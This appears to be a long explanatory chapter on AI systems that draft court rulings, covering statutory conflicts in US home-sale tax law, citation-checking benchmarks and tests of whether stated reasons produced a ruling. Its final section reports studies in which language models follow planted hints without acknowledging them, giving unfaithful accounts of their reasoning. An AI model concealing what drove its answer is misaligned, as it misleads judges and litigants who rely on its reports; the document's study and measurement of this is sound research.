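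The conflict rules don't settle the matter. Marks explains that Congress wrote the provisions at one time, as part of a single scheme and at the same level of specificity. The amendment notes in the code instead show that Congress introduced the modern exclusion in 1997 and rewrote both provisions in July 1998. But the same 1998 Act added the sum of separate limits and the words "whichever is applicable", so neither provision is later. Someone could argue that subsection (c) is more specific because it covers only early sales, but that would establish only that the couple's limit shrinks, not which limit to shrink.

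### The Treasury's answer

The US Treasury settled the question with a regulation. Under eCFR's *§ 1.121-2 Limitations*, if either spouse fails the conditions for the $500,000 limit, the couple's limit is the sum of the two separate limits. eCFR's *§ 1.121-3 Reduced maximum exclusion for taxpayers failing to meet certain requirements* applies this to the couple above. The wife's limit is 365/730 × $250,000, or $125,000, and the couple can exclude $375,000.

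The Treasury adopted these rules on 24 December 2002, more than four years after Congress created the problem. It first considered public comments and held a hearing in January 2001, according to the Federal Register (2002). The rules don't contradict the higher-ranking statute, because they only specify which of its possible readings applies.

Courts may never review the choice. Marks notes that the Treasury's approach usually favours the taxpayer, and people generally can't sue over a rule that benefits them. The couple in the example might be an exception, since they would get $500,000 if a court adopted the joint-limit reading and counted the husband's time.

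An AI adjudicator needs the regulation as well as the statute. With only the statute, it would report that a conflict is still open, although the Treasury resolved it in 2002. Retrieving only part of the regulation could also lead to an error. The general formula in the eCFR text still refers to a limit of "$500,000 for certain joint filers", and the example that excludes this couple from the higher limit comes in a later paragraph. If the search software passes the formula to the language model without the example, the model may compute the joint limit and cite the regulation as support.

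### Searching for facts that separate two readings

Nobody needs a computer to see that $375,000 and $250,000 differ. The difficulty is finding the facts that produce the difference, in a statute with many conditions. Lawsky established the conflict partly with a theorem prover, which is software that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The program she used is called Z3. A simplified version of the search has five steps:

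1. The programmer turns the facts into variables. Here h and w are the months for which the husband and wife qualify, counting no more than 24 for either.
2. The programmer writes the separate-limits reading as a formula: S = $250,000 × h/24 + $250,000 × w/24.
3. The programmer writes the joint-limit reading as another formula, here with the shorter period: J = $500,000 × (the smaller of h and w)/24.
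4. The programmer adds the condition that S and J are different.
5. The prover searches for values of h and w that satisfy all the conditions. It either returns such values or proves that none exist.

One solution is h = 24 and w = 12, which is the couple in the example. Anyone can check this by putting the two numbers into the formulas.

Algebra gives all the solutions in this small case. The gap between the readings is $250,000 × |h − w|/24, so the readings agree only when both spouses qualify for the same number of months. Yadamsuren and colleagues varied the time since one spouse last used the exclusion, while the couple met every other condition. The gap was about $240,000 at one month, about $10,000 at 23 months and zero at 24.

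A prover can also show that two readings always give the same result. If the joint-limit reading uses the average of the two periods, its formula becomes $500,000 × ((h + w)/2)/24, which equals S for all values of h and w, so there is no conflict to resolve.

Lawsky's program tries the shorter, longer and average periods, and measures time in days, months or years, because the statute leaves these choices open too. Yadamsuren and colleagues reproduced the results. With days and the longer period, the readings give $251,027 and $251,370, which is consistent with spouses who qualify for 366 and 367 days. A one-day difference between the spouses can therefore produce a conflict, although a court would rarely consider a difference of $343.

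The programmer has to keep the conflicting readings separate because, in standard logic, a contradiction allows a program to prove anything, which logicians call the principle of explosion. Suppose the code states both that the couple's limit is $375,000 and that it isn't. The first statement implies that either the limit is $375,000 or the couple owe no tax. The second statement rules out the first option, so the program concludes that the couple owe no tax. It could "prove" that they owe a million dollars in the same way. Lawsky points out that in law, an apparent inconsistency only means that people need further guidance.

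### A language that requires an order of priority

Another approach is to prevent programs from containing unresolved conflicts. *Catala* (Merigoux, 2021) presents a programming language for legislation and reports that using it helped lawyers and programmers better understand what the legislature intended.

Catala follows the usual structure of statutes, in which a general rule comes first and exceptions override it. In the deposit example, the programmer would write the 30-day deadline as the general rule and label the 45-day deadline as an exception for student housing. The program then applies 45 days to student tenancies and 30 days to all others. If the programmer enters both deadlines without stating which takes precedence, the program reports a conflict when both apply to a student's case, instead of choosing one.

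For section 121, the programmer must specify whether the reduction for an early sale applies to each spouse's limit or to the couple's $500,000 limit. Tax forms now resolve such ambiguities without disclosing them. Lawsky proposes that each piece of code correspond to a provision of the statute, with a note wherever the programmers had to resolve an ambiguity. The software's explanation could then include the ambiguity whenever its resolution changed the amount of tax.

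These explanations would be faithful in the same sense as the trace in Linna and Linna's consumer-claims system. But Catala accepts any order of priority, including a wrong one, so a programmer can remove the error message by labelling either deadline as the exception. The note beside the code should name the regulation or judgment that justifies the order, so that a lawyer can check it.

### Asking a language model to find the conflict

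Encoding a statute by hand takes time, so a builder might prefer to give the text to a language model and ask for inconsistencies. Yadamsuren and colleagues tried this with section 121 and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They used three prompts, once each, and a human with legal training scored the answers:

- The first prompt asked for any inconsistencies. GPT-4o missed the known conflict.
- The second added that two rules both seem to apply in some situation and sometimes give different outcomes. GPT-4o pointed to a different pair of provisions, on sales within two years of an earlier sale.
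- The third quoted the phrase "whichever is applicable" and asked whether it was inconsistent. GPT-4o explained the conflict correctly.

The model thus succeeded only when the prompt contained the problematic words. Yadamsuren and colleagues then repeated the exercise, attaching to each prompt a version of the statute written in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. GPT-4o again succeeded only with the third prompt, and this time its explanation left out the provision on separate limits, which is half of the conflict.

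Running the Prolog code directly worked much better. It found the conflict in every test that contained one, reported none when both spouses fully qualified, and gave the same output each time. An automated search also produced new examples, such as a married couple with limits of $489,583 and $479,167. Yadamsuren and colleagues conclude that logical programs should detect conflicts and language models should help write those programs.

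The comparison is not entirely fair, because GPT-4o had to find an ambiguity in a legal text, while the final Prolog program only had to calculate whether two supplied formulas gave different numbers. GPT-4o's original encoding contained only the separate-limits reading, so it could not detect a conflict. The second reading came later, when GPT-5 compared the code with Lawsky's published program. This check also exposed three other errors, including one that reduced the exclusion for people who already met the two-year requirements.

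The experiment covers only one known conflict in one section. OpenAI has also replaced GPT-4o several times since, and current models would probably do better with the vaguer prompts. Still, the results show that a logical program can be consistent and miss a conflict because nobody encoded the second reading. A sensible builder would have a language model propose alternative readings, ask a lawyer to reject the implausible ones, and use a prover to find the facts on which the remaining readings lead to different outcomes.

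### Contradictory facts

The case papers can be inconsistent too. If a file describes a couple as both married and unmarried on the same date, no conflict rule can settle which is true, and the court has to look at the evidence. An AI adjudicator should detect such contradictions before it applies any law.

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, tested six language models on 91 short US tax cases. They created 108 variants by adding a sentence that contradicted a fact about marriage, dependants or the type of tax return. In one, Alice and Bob file both jointly and separately for the same year. The models had to return an amount of tax, or an empty answer if the facts didn't determine one.

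On the original cases, four of the models came within 10% of the correct answer 89% to 97% of the time. When an added sentence made the facts contradictory, they gave an empty answer at most 15% of the time and the answer to the original case 63% to 76% of the time. GPT-5 mini, for example, calculated Alice's tax as $6,621 with and without the contradiction.

The same four models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions when Sadowski and Chudziak asked them to check the facts instead of calculating the tax. GPT-5 mini then described the conflict between the joint and separate returns precisely. Repeating the calculation and looking for disagreements detected only 11% to 35% of the contradictions.

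A builder can therefore add a separate checking step and withhold the answer whenever it reports a contradiction. In the experiment, this lowered accuracy on the original cases by at most about five percentage points. Only the models' reports of contradictions were reliable enough to act on, because the models also described 80% of the original cases as missing some fact.

Detection also depended on the type of contradiction. The four models caught at least 95% of the conflicts about joint and separate returns but only 30% to 59% of those about dependants. Sadowski and Chudziak point out that some of the conflicts about dependants may not be real contradictions, since a taxpayer can have a child who doesn't legally count as a dependant. A checker needs to know the law to recognise which facts are incompatible.

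None of the six models is among the strongest available now, and the answer format didn't let them mention a doubt and still calculate the tax. The study also concerns facts, so it doesn't show how well a checking step would detect conflicts between statutes. But it gives a builder good reason to ask about conflicts separately, before asking for a ruling.

### False alarms

A conflict checker that works well on a single case can produce many useless warnings when it searches a whole body of law. Suppose it compares 10,000 pairs of provisions, of which 20 really conflict. If it detects 80% of the real conflicts and wrongly flags 2% of the other pairs, it will produce 16 correct warnings and about 200 false ones.

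| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conflict | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No conflict | about 200 | about 9,780 | 9,980 |
| Total | about 216 | about 9,784 | 10,000 |

Only about one warning in 13 is correct. Real conflicts are rare, so even a small error rate on the thousands of harmless pairs produces more false warnings than correct ones. At 20 minutes per warning, a lawyer would need 72 hours to check the whole list, and four conflicts would still be undetected.

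A 2% false-alarm rate is realistic for a language model. The checkers in the Sadowski and Chudziak experiment wrongly reported contradictions in 0% to 5.5% of the original cases. The two models with no false reports were tested on only 91 distinct original cases. A model that raises false alarms 1% of the time could easily raise none in a test that small, but it would still raise about 100 in 10,000 pairs.

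The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of provisions. A code with 142 provisions has about 10,000 pairs, and one with 2,000 provisions has nearly two million. At the same error rate, the larger code would produce about 40,000 false alarms. Checking pairs also isn't enough, because the conflict in section 121 involves three rules together, which are the $500,000 limit, the separate limits and the reduction for early sales. A code with 142 provisions has more than 467,000 groups of three.

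However, an AI adjudicator only has to check the provisions that bear on the dispute, not the whole code. Twelve provisions form 66 pairs, so a 2% error rate gives one or two false alarms, which a judge can read. This narrower search will miss any conflict involving a statute that the retrieval software didn't find.

The checker can also include an example with each warning, so that lawyers can dismiss false warnings faster. A lawyer could spend an afternoon investigating a warning that says only "These provisions may be inconsistent." If the warning instead describes a couple with 24 and 12 months and gives the limit under each reading, the lawyer can check the calculation in a few minutes. A theorem prover generates such examples automatically, but an error in encoding the statutes will produce convincing examples of conflicts that don't exist.

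### Who may resolve a conflict

Lawsky argues that Congress, the courts and government agencies should resolve inconsistencies in the law, and that code should represent the law as the relevant branch has resolved it. This is because, as Marks explains, a programmer is usually not a legal actor. When no official guidance exists, the code should flag the conflict and show the alternatives.

This argument is persuasive for tax software that millions of people use. A programmer who chose the joint-limit reading with the shorter period would have raised many couples' taxes without a vote, a hearing or a published reason. The Treasury's choice went through a public process, and Congress can overrule it.

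A court, though, has to decide the case. Article 4 of the French Civil Code exposes judges to prosecution if they refuse to rule because the law is silent or obscure. A couple who sold their house before the Treasury acted still needed to know what they owed, and an AI adjudicator that answered only "the statute is inconsistent" would not have helped them.

The two positions are compatible when the system drafts and a judge decides, since courts are among the bodies Lawsky wants to resolve conflicts. The system can present both readings, the result of each and the conflict rules it considered. The judge then chooses, and the ruling gives her reasons. The system should ask her to choose before it writes the reasons, because if she first sees a polished draft for one reading, she may never seriously consider the other.

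For a system that decides alone, the safest arrangement is to send the case to a judge whenever the readings lead to different outcomes. That will happen less often than the number of conflicts suggests, because many conflicts don't affect the result. For the couple in the example, it depends on how much gain they made:

| Gain on the house | Taxable gain, separate limits ($375,000) | Taxable gain, joint limit, shorter period ($250,000) | Taxable gain, joint limit, longer period ($500,000) |
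|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $300,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $0 |
| $450,000 | $75,000 | $200,000 | $0 |

If the couple's gain is $200,000, they owe no tax on the sale under any reading, so the system can rule without choosing one. Someone has to choose if the gain is $450,000, because the result then depends on the reading.

A court could instead approve a default in advance, such as resolving doubts in the taxpayer's favour. This would be quicker, and at least the choice would be official and public. But a default can easily give the wrong answer. Marks mentions a traditional rule that courts should interpret tax exemptions strictly against the taxpayer. A system that followed it would have given the couple $250,000, while the Treasury later settled on $375,000. By then the system might have applied the lower limit in thousands of cases.

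The worst option is to let the language model choose between the readings with no record of the choice. Its ruling would give the limit as $250,000, cite subsection (c) correctly, and leave the couple no reason to suspect that another reading existed. The record of a ruling should therefore list the conflicting provisions, the outcome under each reading, and the person or body that chose between them. If a regulation determined the choice, the record should cite that regulation, because the couple may want to challenge it.

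A public list of unresolved conflicts would also help people looking for tax shelters, which combine provisions to reduce tax in ways Congress never intended. Lawsky expects that coded tax law would make shelters much easier to find. But she argues that private firms can encode the law themselves and keep what they find secret, so the government is worse off if it doesn't look. Withholding the list would mainly disadvantage litigants who can't afford such a firm.

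Marks suggests that such code could help people advise the Treasury on where guidance is most urgent. A court could also send the ministry every conflict that changed an outcome, with the number of cases and the money at stake.

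## Checking the citations in a draft ruling

An AI adjudicator can list its sources and the conflicts among them and still cite a decision that doesn't exist, or apply a version of a statute that took effect too late to govern the dispute. Before a judge relies on a draft, someone should run five checks on each citation. The checks go roughly from quickest to slowest, so that the reviewer catches a nonexistent case before spending time on its reasoning.

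| Check | Who can settle it | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Software with a complete database | A search finds nothing, or finds a different case |
| The quoted words are in it | Software with the official text | The wording or page number doesn't match |
| It was in force on the relevant date | Software with dated versions, once a lawyer has settled the date | Only a comparison of versions reveals it |
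| It supports the claim | A lawyer, with software to flag doubtful citations | The source is on the right topic, but its rule is narrower or different |
| No contrary binding authority is missing | A lawyer, and never with certainty | Nothing in the draft reveals it |

### Whether the source exists

Invented cases became notorious in 2023, when a US court sanctioned lawyers in Mata v. Avianca for filing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested four then-current models with more than 800,000 queries about federal cases. On direct questions about real cases, such as who wrote an opinion, the models were wrong between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time. These rates don't measure how often the models invent citations. The models did best when asked whether a case existed, but partly because they tended to say yes about any case,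 so asking a model is a poor way to check that a case exists.

For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for court documents and looked up the more than 8,000 resulting citations in CourtListener, a free database, and Westlaw, a commercial one. The share of invented citations fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify.

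The best current models rarely invent statutes. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) asked 33 models about 500 Thai court cases without letting them search, and checked every section they cited against the national statute book. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. The worst model, a small one with downloadable weights, invented 53%. Extra legal training lowered GLM 5.3 Flash's rate only modestly, from 14.9% to 11.1%.

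A court shouldn't assume that a model that is reliable on statutes is equally reliable on cases, whose citations consist largely of arbitrary volume and page numbers. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026) tested 21 models on US case law without a search tool, and even the strongest scored below 7 out of 100 at retrieving or completing citations. Telling the models to express uncertainty prevented some confidently invented citations but didn't improve accuracy.

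The existence check also depends on the database. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, checked 400 answers about Ukrainian law against two versions of the same citation database. The share of statute citations that appeared to be invented was 15% to 21% with the smaller version and 0.1% to 1.1% with the larger one. All 54 citations flagged with the smaller version named real provisions. Of the four flagged with the larger version, two named articles beyond the end of their code and one named a real article that no court in the database had cited. Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, which may have been a repealed provision. Software should therefore report citations missing from the database as "not found" rather than "invented", and leave a person to investigate.

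### Whether the quoted words are in it

Ordinary text comparison can do this check without a language model if the court has the official text. It will catch a single altered word, which a model may miss.

Liu and colleagues tested models as citation checkers on 390 excerpts. These came from a collection of 1,300, most of them taken from real appeal briefs in which the researchers had planted errors. For the altered quotations, they replaced one or two words with synonyms. The models could search CourtListener and the web. This is the share of errors that two of them caught:

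| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 100% | 94% |
| The name and reference belong to different cases | 100% | 84% |
| The page number is wrong | 53% | 4% |
| The quotation is altered | 95% | 72% |
| The citation misstates what the court held | 83% | 66% |

GPT-5 caught more errors than Claude Code but raised far more false alarms. Only 41% of the passages it flagged contained an error, compared with 76% for Claude Code. Newer models have replaced both, but a better model can't supply missing data. About a fifth of the opinions the checkers retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The checkers also found more than ten mistakes that the briefs' lawyers had made themselves.

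An accurate quotation can still mislead if it comes from a dissent, or from a passage where the court summarises an argument it later rejects.

### Whether it was in force on the relevant date

Suppose the draft ruling in the deposit case contains this sentence: "The landlord was late, because section 12 of the Housing Deposits Act required him to send the list 'within 30 days after the tenancy ends'." The tenancy ended on 10 March 2025, and he sent the list 41 days later, on 20 April.

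The Act exists and its section 12 contains the quoted words, so the citation passes the existence and quotation checks. But suppose the legislature shortened the deadline from 45 days to 30 for tenancies ending on or after 1 January 2026. The earlier version governs this tenancy, and the landlord met its 45-day deadline with four days to spare. The citation therefore fails the date check, and the draft rules for the wrong party.

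A clerk who checked the draft against the current statute would find the same words and might approve the citation. To catch the mistake, software needs every dated version of section 12 and the date that determines which one applies. A lawyer may have to determine that date, because it could be the day the tenancy ended, the day the tenant sued or the day of the ruling.

A real Thai case in *NitiBench+* has the same structure. In 2014 the Supreme Court refused a dead woman's sister an old-age payment because the statute's list of heirs didn't include siblings. A 2015 amendment added them. A model awarded the sister the money when given the amended text, but agreed with the court when given the 2014 text. A change to a single cross-reference can matter as much, as in a bankruptcy case where one removed a buyer's protection.

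Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that 50.7% of 156,650 Thai decisions, some from as early as 1935, cite law that the legislature has since amended or repealed. They also gave 13 models either the current text or the text in force at the time. When an amendment changed the relevant rule, using the current text lowered the models' scores by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. When it changed only the wording, the scores stayed the same. The models' agreement with the court on which sections to cite barely changed in either case, so comparing section numbers would miss most of these errors.

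### Recognising overruled decisions

For cases, the date check requires a record of how later courts treated each decision, such as Shepard's Citations. CourtListener doesn't keep one.

*CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) tested whether a model could do without such a record. Its dataset contains 6,294 claims about US Supreme Court law in everyday language. Each claim is labelled supported, refuted or overruled, where "overruled" means that it rests on a holding the Court later abandoned. GPT-4o had to choose the right label and name the cases that justified it. It chose correctly for 60% of the 500 test claims, but scored only 0.232 out of 1 for finding the cases. Web search lowered the results to 57% and 0.212, partly because it turned up cases outside the permitted list.

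These figures are a poor measure of performance on overruled holdings. Of the test claims, 280 are supported, so a program that always answered "supported" would be right 56% of the time. Only 43 are overruled, so a model could miss all of them and still score 91%. The labels were also hard to produce. Human reviewers accepted about 90% of the supported and refuted claims they examined, but only 74% of the overruled ones. The software identified overrulings partly by searching for later cases that ended in "reversed" or "remanded", but those words describe what happened to the lower court's judgment, not to an earlier precedent.

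*CaseFacts* is better evidence that a model can choose the right label without finding the authority for it. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer models would probably do better.

### What a model checks when it has a record

A builder might give a second model a record of amendments and ask it to check the draft. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) examined what such a checker relies on in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* They used internet technical standards instead of statutes because the publisher keeps an exact list of which standard replaced which. For each of 48 replacements, they wrote an answer that cited the old standard after the new one had replaced it. They gave the checkers the titles, dates and summaries of both standards.

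With a correct record, the four models caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A simple lookup in the record would have caught all 48. Shah and colleagues then removed half the replacements, so that the record wrongly listed 24 old standards as still in force. The models caught this many of those 24:

| Model | Documents only | With the incomplete record | With the incomplete record and a warning |
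|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

All four models did worse with the record than without it and usually approved the outdated citation without comment. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, helped little. A warning that the record might omit replacements helped three of the models but also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5, for example, again flagged 8 of 48 standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. Shah and colleagues suggest that the models had switched from relying on the record to relying on the documents, rather than weighing one against the other.

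The experiment is small, and legislatures often amend a statute one subsection at a time instead of replacing all of it. Still, a court that tests its checker only with a complete record will learn almost nothing about it. The court should test again with some entries removed. It could also run the lookup separately, give the model only the documents, and send any disagreement between the two to a lawyer.

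### Whether the source supports the claim

A citation can be real, accurate and current and still not support the sentence it follows. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A system answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A), which sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

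Taranukhin and Shwartz propose more precise labels than "supported" and "unsupported". A source may support a claim directly, through an inference or only in part. It may also contradict the claim, not address it or not apply to the case, and sometimes the law is unsettled. In the appeal example, the source supports a general statement about civil appeals but not the advice to this person. Software can suggest a label, but a lawyer should confirm it whenever the claim affects the outcome, because automated checkers make some of the same mistakes as the systems they check.

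Commercial research tools also fail this check. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a preregistered evaluation in which such tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. The tools retrieve real documents, and some vendors had advertised them as free of hallucinations. Taranukhin and Shwartz describe the errors as incorrect or misgrounded answers, a broader category than invented cases. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) complained that the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis often cite cases that "do not stand for the principles" the tools attribute to them.

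### Whether contrary authority is missing

The other checks start from a citation in the draft, so they don't cover authorities the draft leaves out. A draft in the landlord's favour could accurately quote a real lower court decision that excused a late list, but omit the binding appeal decision that allows no exceptions. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept arguments for changing the law only if the person making them states the current law accurately and discloses the opposing authority.

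*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) measured how much law commercial tools miss by asking 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether US states have particular rules on unemployment insurance. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the rules in the answer key. Westlaw AI found 91%, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Overall, Lexis+ AI answered 64% of the questions correctly and Westlaw AI 58%, while answering yes every time would have scored 50%.

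The answer key was incomplete too. It came from a survey that takes government attorneys more than six months, and a research tool called STARA found rules that the attorneys had missed. Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. Some of the researchers had helped develop STARA, and they didn't make the same corrections for the commercial tools, so the comparison may favour STARA. Other public evidence is limited. Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared three legal products and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 US research questions, but the market leaders were absent, according to *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

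If attorneys can miss rules after months of work, no court can certify that a draft omits no relevant rule. It can reduce the risk by running a separate search for authorities that weigh against the proposed result and saving the queries. Software can also list every authority the parties cited that the draft doesn't mention. A lawyer must then decide whether each one is binding and conflicts with the draft.

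### Correct citations and the actual decision

A draft can pass all five checks even though its sources had no effect on the outcome. A system can decide first and find support afterwards, much as Hutcheson described working from a hunch to an opinion. In the original deposit case, the statute, the precedent and the dates were all correct, but the law firm's letterhead had determined who won. Where the law leaves more discretion, a system that has settled on a result can keep searching until it finds a respectable authority for it.

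Capable models often don't need the sources they retrieve. In the *NitiBench+* tests, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 out of 10 from memory and 7.78 with a search tool. It would probably have given much the same answer to many questions without the search results, though the average scores don't show which ones.

The system's log provides a partial test. If it shows that the model wrote the outcome before the search began, the retrieved passages can't have produced that outcome. If the search came first, that proves much less, because the model may have favoured one side from the moment it processed the case papers. Only a paired-case test can show whether a source mattered.

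## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the ruling

Accurate citations show that a ruling has support in the law. To find out whether the stated reasons also produced the ruling, an auditor has to change something and see whether the outcome changes. What to change depends on the kind of explanation the system gives.

| Explanation | What the reader gets | What would make it faithful |
|---|---|---|
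| Word-importance scores | A number for each word or passage in the case papers | Changing the high-scoring passages changes the outcome, and changing the others doesn't |
| Written reasoning | Text that the model generates before or with the ruling | It names the factors that changed the outcome, and only those |
| Argument structure | Claims, objections and exceptions, with the links between them | The software computes the outcome from the structure |
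| Interpretable model | The rules or formula that the system applies | The published rules are the ones that decide the case |

The law may not require a faithful explanation, and human judges often don't give one. But if a vendor claims that an explanation reports how the system decided, a court can test that claim.

### Scores for individual words

LIME and SHAP, the best-known word-importance methods, both run the model on altered copies of the text. LIME hides words at random and fits the results with a simple formula in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount. SHAP compares the results with and without each passage and averages the difference over the possible combinations of the other passages.

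The deposit case is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that only two things in the file affect the model, the late date on the landlord's list and the law firm's letterhead:

| What the file contains | Probability of a ruling for the tenant |
|---|---|
| Date and letterhead | 0.90 |
| Date only | 0.30 |
| Letterhead only | 0.85 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

Adding the letterhead raises the probability by 0.65 if the date is missing and by 0.60 if it is present, so its SHAP score is the average, 0.625. Adding the date raises the probability by 0.10 without the letterhead and by 0.05 with it, so its score is 0.075. The two scores add up to 0.70, the difference in probability between the full file and a file with neither.

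Twenty passages have more than a million combinations, so the software tries only a sample. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SHAP still runs the model 500 more times by default to explain one decision, and LIME runs it 5,000 times. Both methods also work best when the output is a probability that changes gradually. A ruling is usually for one side or the other, so a passage's moderate influence may not show unless the auditor repeats each run and counts the results.

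Rawal and colleagues propose a method that needs no extra runs of the model. It estimates, from the model's existing decisions, how much each feature helps to predict them. This takes much less computation, but a feature can predict a decision without causing it. If tenants with lawyers also send better evidence, the letterhead could score highly even if the model responds only to the evidence. Different methods can also give conflicting explanations. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, SHAP showed age raising the predicted risk, while the new method showed age lowering it.

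A long draft adds another difficulty, because a passage in the file can influence an early sentence of the draft, which then influences the result. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through these intermediate sentences. When the researchers deleted the highest-scoring sentences, this method identified the influential ones better than a simpler method in every comparison. The tests used small models on mathematics and general questions.

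### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers often score an explanation made of selected passages with two measures from *ERASER* (2019), a collection of datasets for testing such explanations. If p is the probability the model gives to its decision, then:

- comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the cited passages)
- sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(cited passages only)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, meaning the decision depends on the cited passages, and low sufficiency, meaning those passages alone nearly reproduce the decision.

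Suppose an explanation of the deposit ruling cites the letterhead. Removing the letterhead lowers the ruling's probability from 0.90 to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. Keeping only the letterhead lowers it from 0.90 to 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. Both are good scores, so the explanation is faithful even though no lawyer would accept it. The draft ruling cites the late date instead and scores 0.05 for comprehensiveness and 0.60 for sufficiency, so its explanation is not faithful.

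*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) found a similar split in real cases. The researchers trained a small language model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, then used several methods to extract the passages behind each prediction. They expressed comprehensiveness and sufficiency as shares of the effect of blanking out the whole text, and reversed the sufficiency score so that higher is better. The best method, MaRC, scored 0.78 for comprehensiveness and 0.61 for sufficiency, compared with 0.45 and 0.25 for words chosen at random. LIME scored only slightly higher than random, with 0.46 and 0.31.

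A legal expert then read only the extracted passages from ten cases in which the court had found a violation, and judged whether they supported that finding and whether they were enough to establish it. MaRC's passages met neither standard in seven cases, and those from a second method, ISR, met neither in nine. Many of the passages were fragments such as "stated that, based". Another expert, who chose passages by hand, mostly picked whole paragraphs.

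The model may rely on patterns that have no legal meaning, or the methods may split sound legal grounds into pieces. Ten cases are too few to tell which, but a litigant couldn't use the fragments either way.

### Gaps in the text

Removing words creates text unlike the model's training data. If the probability falls after the auditor deletes a date, it may have fallen because the sentence no longer makes sense rather than because the date mattered.

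Sufficiency tests can give a model even stranger input. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, kept as little as 1% of a model's input and replaced the rest with placeholders. The model takes at most 512 tokens, so at 1%, a full-length input contained about five words or word fragments and some 500 placeholders. The model's response may depend on the placeholders as much as on the words.

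One remedy is to remove the words from the training texts too and train a new model on the edited texts, so that its training data also contains gaps. But the auditor is then testing a different model from the one that made the decision. When Namazov and colleagues tried this, ISR did better than MaRC, although MaRC had done better on both other measures.

Replacing a fact, as the paired-case test does when it changes day 41 to day 20, is usually better than deleting it. *JPO* (2026), a project on predicting criminal judgments, did this on a larger scale. Lawyers edited one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the severity of an injury or the quantity of a drug, so that the outcome should change. The edited files still read like real ones, and the lawyers could state in advance how a sound decision would change.

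The project also shows how training can produce unfaithful reasons. The researchers used one model to write explanations to train another. The first model had seen the correct judgments, and in early experiments it worked backwards from them. Instructing it to reason forwards from the facts made the second model better at predicting sentences and more consistent in its response to the edits.

A model's faithfulness score and its fairness don't necessarily improve together. El Kacemi and colleagues changed a model's training to try to weaken stereotypes. Differences between demographic groups hardly changed, but the SHAP explanations became less faithful.

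### Planted hints

Because written reasoning lists its factors in words, an auditor can test whether it leaves one out. The auditor asks the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the answer changes to match the hint, the auditor checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They attributed an answer to an authority figure, for example, or arranged the answers in a pattern (Young 2026, *Lie to Me*). The models followed these cues without mentioning them in their explanations. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering. Across six kinds of hint, when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so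 length is no reason to trust an explanation.

Young extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights and 498 multiple-choice questions. The share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among the types of hint, the share was lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint was an answer the model had supposedly given before. Three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so these figures depend on the method used.

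A litigant normally sees the ruling and not the working text, which makes a second analysis more relevant to courts. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where the model had chosen the wrong answer that the hint suggested:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Working text and answer | 32.4% |
| Working text only | 55.4% |
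| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the best rate in the first study, but in 92.5% of its cases here, the words appeared only in the working text. None of the 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, mentioned the hint. A court that can obtain the working text should therefore keep it, though some developers don't release it.

Word searches are crude because a model can use "source" or "evaluation", which both counted as signs of a hint, without acknowledging the hint. Some models would also have chosen the wrong answer without the hint. But neither problem is likely to explain a gap this large between two texts from the same run.

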